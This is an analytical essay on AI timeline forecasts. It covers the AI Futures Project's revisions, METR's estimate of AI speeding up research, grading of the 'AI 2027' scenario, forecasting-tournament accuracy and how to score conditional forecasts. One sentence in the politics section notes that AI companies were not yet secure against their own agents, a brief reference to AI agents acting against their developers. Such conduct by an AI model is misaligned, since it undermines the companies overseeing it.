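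Many reports of the December 2025 revision mistakenly compared a scenario's year with a model's output. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, a Japanese trade-press column by 一色, gave the new model's dates as May 2031 for an AC and July 2034 for superintelligence, and described a delay of about four years from 2027. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră cu privire la* (2026), which relayed a Guardian article, also contrasted the early 2030s with 2027. Lifland's own median had moved by about two years. Kokotajlo's had moved from 2028 to late 2029, though the real change was somewhat larger because the AC comes before an intelligence explosion. In late January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a post to correct such misunderstandings.

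Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, told The Guardian that many other people had also lengthened their timelines over the past year as they realised how uneven AI's abilities are. Three months later, the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines again.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gave four reasons. They had switched to METR's new task set, added three recent models and shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland). Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the time horizon he thought an AC would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one.

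Under a plain exponential, Kokotajlo's shorter doubling time accounts for three-quarters of the 24-month change, and his lower target accounts for the rest. With a starting horizon of 1.5 hours and a working year of 2,000 hours, the old target of three working years is about 12 doublings away. That takes 66 months at the old rate and 48 months at four months per doubling. Lowering the target to one year removes 1.6 doublings and leaves 42 months. His published median moved by less because his model uses a steeper curve.

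In August, the new methods based on uplift and revenue moved the medians earlier again. Lifland's AC date was then about two and a half years earlier than it had been in December. In November, less than three months later, his SAR median moved from about 2030 to 2027.

A forecaster who can predict the direction of the next revision should already have made it, so good forecasts ought to move in both directions. The group's forecasts did so over its first year, but all three revisions in 2026 moved the dates earlier. If each had been equally likely to go either way, three in a row would go the same direction a quarter of the time, so the run doesn't establish that the group reacts too slowly. Mowshowitz writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* (thezvi) that a lot of November's changes looked like people belatedly making updates they should have made months before, when Anthropic and OpenAI were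 already describing their internal progress.

### The update of November 10, 2026

Lifland and colleagues say that METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest single influence on their new forecast. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, as METR guessed, AI's share gives a speed-up of

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7.

The group then estimated the arrival of an SAR in several ways:

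| Method | Date for an SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend research taste at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model, assuming a software-only singularity | Sometime in 2027 |
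| AI Futures Model, using only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first four methods assume that automation does not speed progress up further, so their forecasts are too late if it does. But the staff's reports could be exaggerated, which would make the second method's forecast too early. Most of these methods rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is little evidence that the company is typical or that its figures are right.

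The last method gives the earliest date and is the hardest to interpret. The AI Futures Model produces thousands of possible histories, each with different parameter values. The forecasters kept only those that matched METR's estimate and looked at when an SAR arrived in them. Even under Kokotajlo's August parameters, fewer than 4% of histories were this fast, so the February date comes from histories that the group had considered very unlikely three months earlier.

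Filtering is a reasonable way to learn from evidence if the model is roughly right and the measurement is good. When an outcome had a probability below 4%, a forecaster should also suspect one or the other. Suppose that the true speed-up is either 1.7, with a prior probability of 4%, or 1.3, with 96%, and that METR's evidence would be ten times as likely in the first case. Then the probability of 1.7 after seeing the evidence is

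(0.04 × 10) / (0.04 × 10 + 0.96 × 1) ≈ 29%.

Treating 1.7 as certain skips this step. But Kokotajlo's August model could have been too slow, and then 4% would be the wrong starting point. The group examined several explanations for its error, including wrong parameters and missing model components, but reached no firm conclusion. It also found that requiring the histories to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 moved the SAR's date later.

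Zvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026. But six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had put it at 1.5 or more in its documentation for Opus 5.5. Naam cites work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation, but not in every other input. If AI caused only 40% of the increase, the speed-up from AI would be about 1.4, much closer to what Greenblatt expected.

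Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the update but not its size. He puts an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that people are starting to treat superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. This is partly because past observations are noisy, and when growth is accelerating, a small error in the estimated acceleration can move a forecast date by years. He wants plans that would work whether or not the crucial events come in 2027.

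### Grading *AI 2027* by pace

Readers can check a detailed scenario against events every few months. The AI Futures Project expresses the result as a pace. If revenue reaches a given level twelve months after publication instead of the nine in the scenario, it has moved at 75% of the scenario's pace.

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025 and found that overall progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In August it put the figure at 70–90%, depending on which quantities it included and how it averaged them. The group had changed the list of predictions it graded, so the higher figure doesn't show that AI progress sped up between the two grades. It dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025, and began grading uplift inside companies separately from uplift for the public.

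An outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, had been more favourable. It found that essentially everything the scenario predicted for August 2025 had happened by the end of September. That put events about a month behind after six months, or at about 83% of the predicted pace. These were the easiest predictions to check, as noted in the post.

Second Thoughts objected that an average hides the most important measure, uplift. In the February grading, uplift was only 17% of the prediction, and benchmark scores and data-centre construction accounted for most of the 65% average. Second Thoughts argued that a scenario about AI automating research could hardly be on track if AI was barely helping researchers. Revenue, a better sign of usefulness, was at 80% of the prediction. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that revenue had since risen above the scenario's figure.

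Uplift got a low grade partly because the group now thinks AI was helping less in April 2025 than it had assumed. Suppose the scenario had uplift rising from 1.3 to 1.6 in a year, but it actually rose from 1.1 to 1.4. The gain is the same, but the scenario reached 1.4 after only four months, so the pace is calculated as 33%. The group accepts that reality is behind schedule in such a case, and also that pace is an awkward way to express the delay.

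The group's largest error was in forecasting how much attention the public would pay to AI. The survey it had chosen to measure this showed no increase, although AI seemed much more prominent than a year before.

The scenario's writers considered it fast, so a pace below 100% isn't a failure. Kokotajlo's median of 2028 was about a year later than the scenario, so he implicitly expected a pace of around 70%. Lifland forecast a superhuman coder in 2030, compared with March 2027 in the scenario, which implied a pace below 40%. By August 2026, the measured pace was at or above what Kokotajlo had expected and about twice what Lifland had expected. Lifland's later revisions are consistent with his forecast having been too slow.

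Naam grades the scenario more harshly. A chart published with *AI 2027* projected that by late 2026 AI would complete tasks that take people months, with an 80% success rate. On real work, the comparable task length was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam's corrections for flawed tasks, and nine minutes at Google. He concludes that the scenario was more than 100 times too high. But the chart was based on METR's kind of task, and the forecast came with a warning that real work would be harder. Naam's own figures put the task length on benchmarks at 33 times the OpenAI figure, or nearly nine hours, which is still only about one-nineteenth of a working month. If each doubling is faster than the last, AI can be four doublings short of the forecast but only some months behind it, so this gap is compatible with progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

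The claim that AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario uses a different measure from pace. Pace compares how far many quantities have come since April 2025. The November figure takes one quantity, the factor by which AI currently speeds up progress, and compares the date it reached 1.7 with the date in the scenario. Acceleration can therefore be ahead of the scenario while overall pace is behind it.

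AI's help to researchers was also the scenario's weakest prediction in February, and by November a closely related quantity was ahead of the scenario. Some of that reversal may be real, but the evidence also changed, from the group's estimate of uplift to an inference from METR's report. If AI accounts for 80% of the gain throughout METR's range of 1.3 to 3, its speed-up is between 1.2 and 2.6, and at the low end it might not be ahead of the scenario.

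### How forecasting panels have done

Panels give probabilities, so their accuracy is easier to score than a story's. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, who made forecasts, argued about them and revised them. Four questions about AI had answers by mid-2025. The institute calculated the probability that each group had given to what actually happened:

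| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters' median date had been 2035 and the experts' 2030.

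The same advances raised the results on all four questions, so the tournament is closer to one or two large errors than to four. The superforecasters' forecasts would give the combined outcome a chance of about 1 in 32,000 only if the questions were independent. Still, both groups erred in the same direction, and the superforecasters, who were invited for their record on other subjects, did worse. A reader could fairly move their current AGI dates somewhat earlier in response, though it is unclear by how much, since good benchmark scores do not guarantee that AGI is near.

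LEAP is too young for a full score, but its forecasts of when the 80% time horizon will reach eight hours also look too late. According to Naam, Claude Mythos Preview has reached four hours on METR's chart, one doubling short of that target. His figures imply nine hours in late 2026, though that estimate comes from an index of benchmarks, not a direct measurement by METR. If it is right, both forecasts would be too late, but the superforecasters' 2028 would be closer than the experts' 2030.

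The pilot study that METR ran with the same institute cannot yet be scored on its main question, which was whether progress would triple in speed over some two-year period before 2029. Two years at 1.9 times the old pace would produce less than four years' worth of progress, and the question requires six. One of the panel's subsidiary judgements has held up so far. METR (2025) reports that both experts and superforecasters thought a large acceleration in physical computation was unlikely, and that they expected improvements made after the main training run to be the most likely source of rapid gains. In its report on Anthropic, METR found no acceleration in training computation that could explain the faster progress.

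Epoch AI's test of trend curves scores extrapolations without waiting for a milestone. Two straight lines with a single change of slope did best on three of the four measures. That favours the November methods that extend the new rate over those in which automation keeps raising it. But the test came before METR published its figures on Anthropic's unreleased models, and those figures cover the months when the effect of automation would have started to show.

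### Scoring the politics separately

A forecaster can be right about the technology and wrong about governments, or the reverse. An early example is Kokotajlo's essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, which described the next five years as a story. It was published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It predicted that the United States would restrict chip sales to China in mid-2024. The restrictions came in October 2022, about 20 months earlier than predicted.

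Some of his technical dates were also too late. The essay predicted that AI would play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta's system Cicero finished in the top 10% of players in an online league in November 2022. He seems to have expected the social effects too soon. Second Thoughts quotes one of the writers of *AI 2027* acknowledging that "AI propaganda hasn't been as effective as feared". The same exchange shows that this fear came from the 2021 essay, because *AI 2027* did not give propaganda much of a role by mid-2026.

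The main political prediction in *AI 2027* for mid-2026 was that China would unite its AI projects and concentrate its chips. In August the AI Futures Project wrote that its members were not China experts but would probably have heard if this had happened. They counted the mid-2026 section as more of a miss than the early-2026 section on the automation of coding. They also marked down the prediction that the leading company would by then be able to resist criminal gangs and disloyal employees, because the real companies were not yet secure against their own agents.

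These errors do not fit into a measure of pace. Revenue can be 80% of the way to a predicted level, but it is not useful to describe an export control as 80% imposed. The errors also have opposite signs, so averaging a policy that came 20 months early with one that has not come at all would give a meaningless number.

A wrong political prediction also does not necessarily make the technical forecast around it wrong. The scenario put the leading Chinese company about six months behind the leading American one, and Epoch's index showed a gap of about seven months. The group also still thought its 12% figure for China's share of the world's AI computation was reasonable. Chinese companies had reached roughly the predicted position without the centralisation that was supposed to get them there. The error therefore matters little so far to someone who only wants a date for an American AC, but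 it would matter a great deal to someone using the scenario to judge how governments react to AI.

Scoring political forecasts properly requires probabilities, and neither the essay nor the scenario included any. The standard measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The panel at the 2023 workshop gave the US a 30% chance of limiting training computation by 2025 if a moderate catastrophe came first, and 10% if not. The US imposed no limit, so the score is 0.09 if the catastrophe occurred and 0.01 if it didn't. Both scores are good, but it is fairly easy to forecast that an unusual law will not pass.

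A harder question from the same workshop shows how much wording matters. Participants gave a 50% chance that three of the largest AI companies would jointly promise to hold back development or deployment before 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some training in 2026, but this would not count because they acted separately and there were only two of them. A forecaster who correctly expected companies to become more cautious could still be scored as wrong on this question.

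### Scoring a conditional forecast after a pause

The same pauses make the technical forecasts harder to score. OpenAI did not start its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28, twelve days after the AI Futures Project published its August forecasts. Read literally, the condition on those forecasts failed almost at once, so nobody can score them. A short pause would not violate the looser November condition.

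A scorer could discard every forecast whose condition fails, but this biases the results if fast progress provokes pauses. If Halstead's 60% for an AC by January 2030 without a slowdown is exactly right, then 60 of 100 possible futures are fast enough to produce an AC by that date if no slowdown occurs. As in the earlier example, governments impose a slowdown in 45% of the 60 fast futures and 7.5% of the 40 slow ones, which removes 27 fast futures and 3 slow ones. The AC arrives on time in 33 of the remaining 70, or 47%, so Halstead's 60% would look too aggressive even though it was correct.

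A more tempting rule is to count a success whenever the milestone arrives on time and to excuse a failure whenever someone slowed development down. This rule has the opposite bias, because it favors the forecaster. A forecast of 2027 counts as a success if an SAR arrives that year despite a pause, but it doesn't count as a failure if a pause is the reason the SAR didn't arrive. Over several forecasts, even a careless forecaster would have a good record.

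The scorer can also correct for the delay. If OpenAI stopped some of its work for 25 days and an SAR arrives on January 10, 2028, it might have arrived in December 2027 without the pause. But nobody knows how much of the 25 days was lost, so the result would depend on an uncertain correction. An SAR that arrives in 2029 is easier to score, because no pause so far could account for a delay of a year or more. The 2026 pauses also ended before the November forecast, whose writers already knew about them, so only later slowdowns should excuse a wrong forecast.

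Even without any slowdown, one missed date would be weak evidence. In *AI #194*, Zvi Mowshowitz warns that some people will treat an uneventful 2027 as proof that those who thought it might be transformative were wrong all along. He compares this with Nate Silver's 2016 presidential election forecast, which gave Donald Trump a real chance when others thought Hillary Clinton was 99% certain to win. If Clinton had won, Silver should have lost only a little credibility.

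Suppose one forecaster gives an SAR in 2027 a 60% chance, another gives it 5%, and nobody slows AI development. If 2027 passes without an SAR, the evidence favours the second forecaster by 0.95 to 0.40, or about 2.4 to 1, which should move an undecided reader somewhat towards that forecaster's view. If an SAR does arrive that year, the evidence favours the first forecaster by 0.60 to 0.05, or 12 to 1, which should largely settle the disagreement. If companies agree to a long pause in early 2027, the forecasts can't be compared this way.
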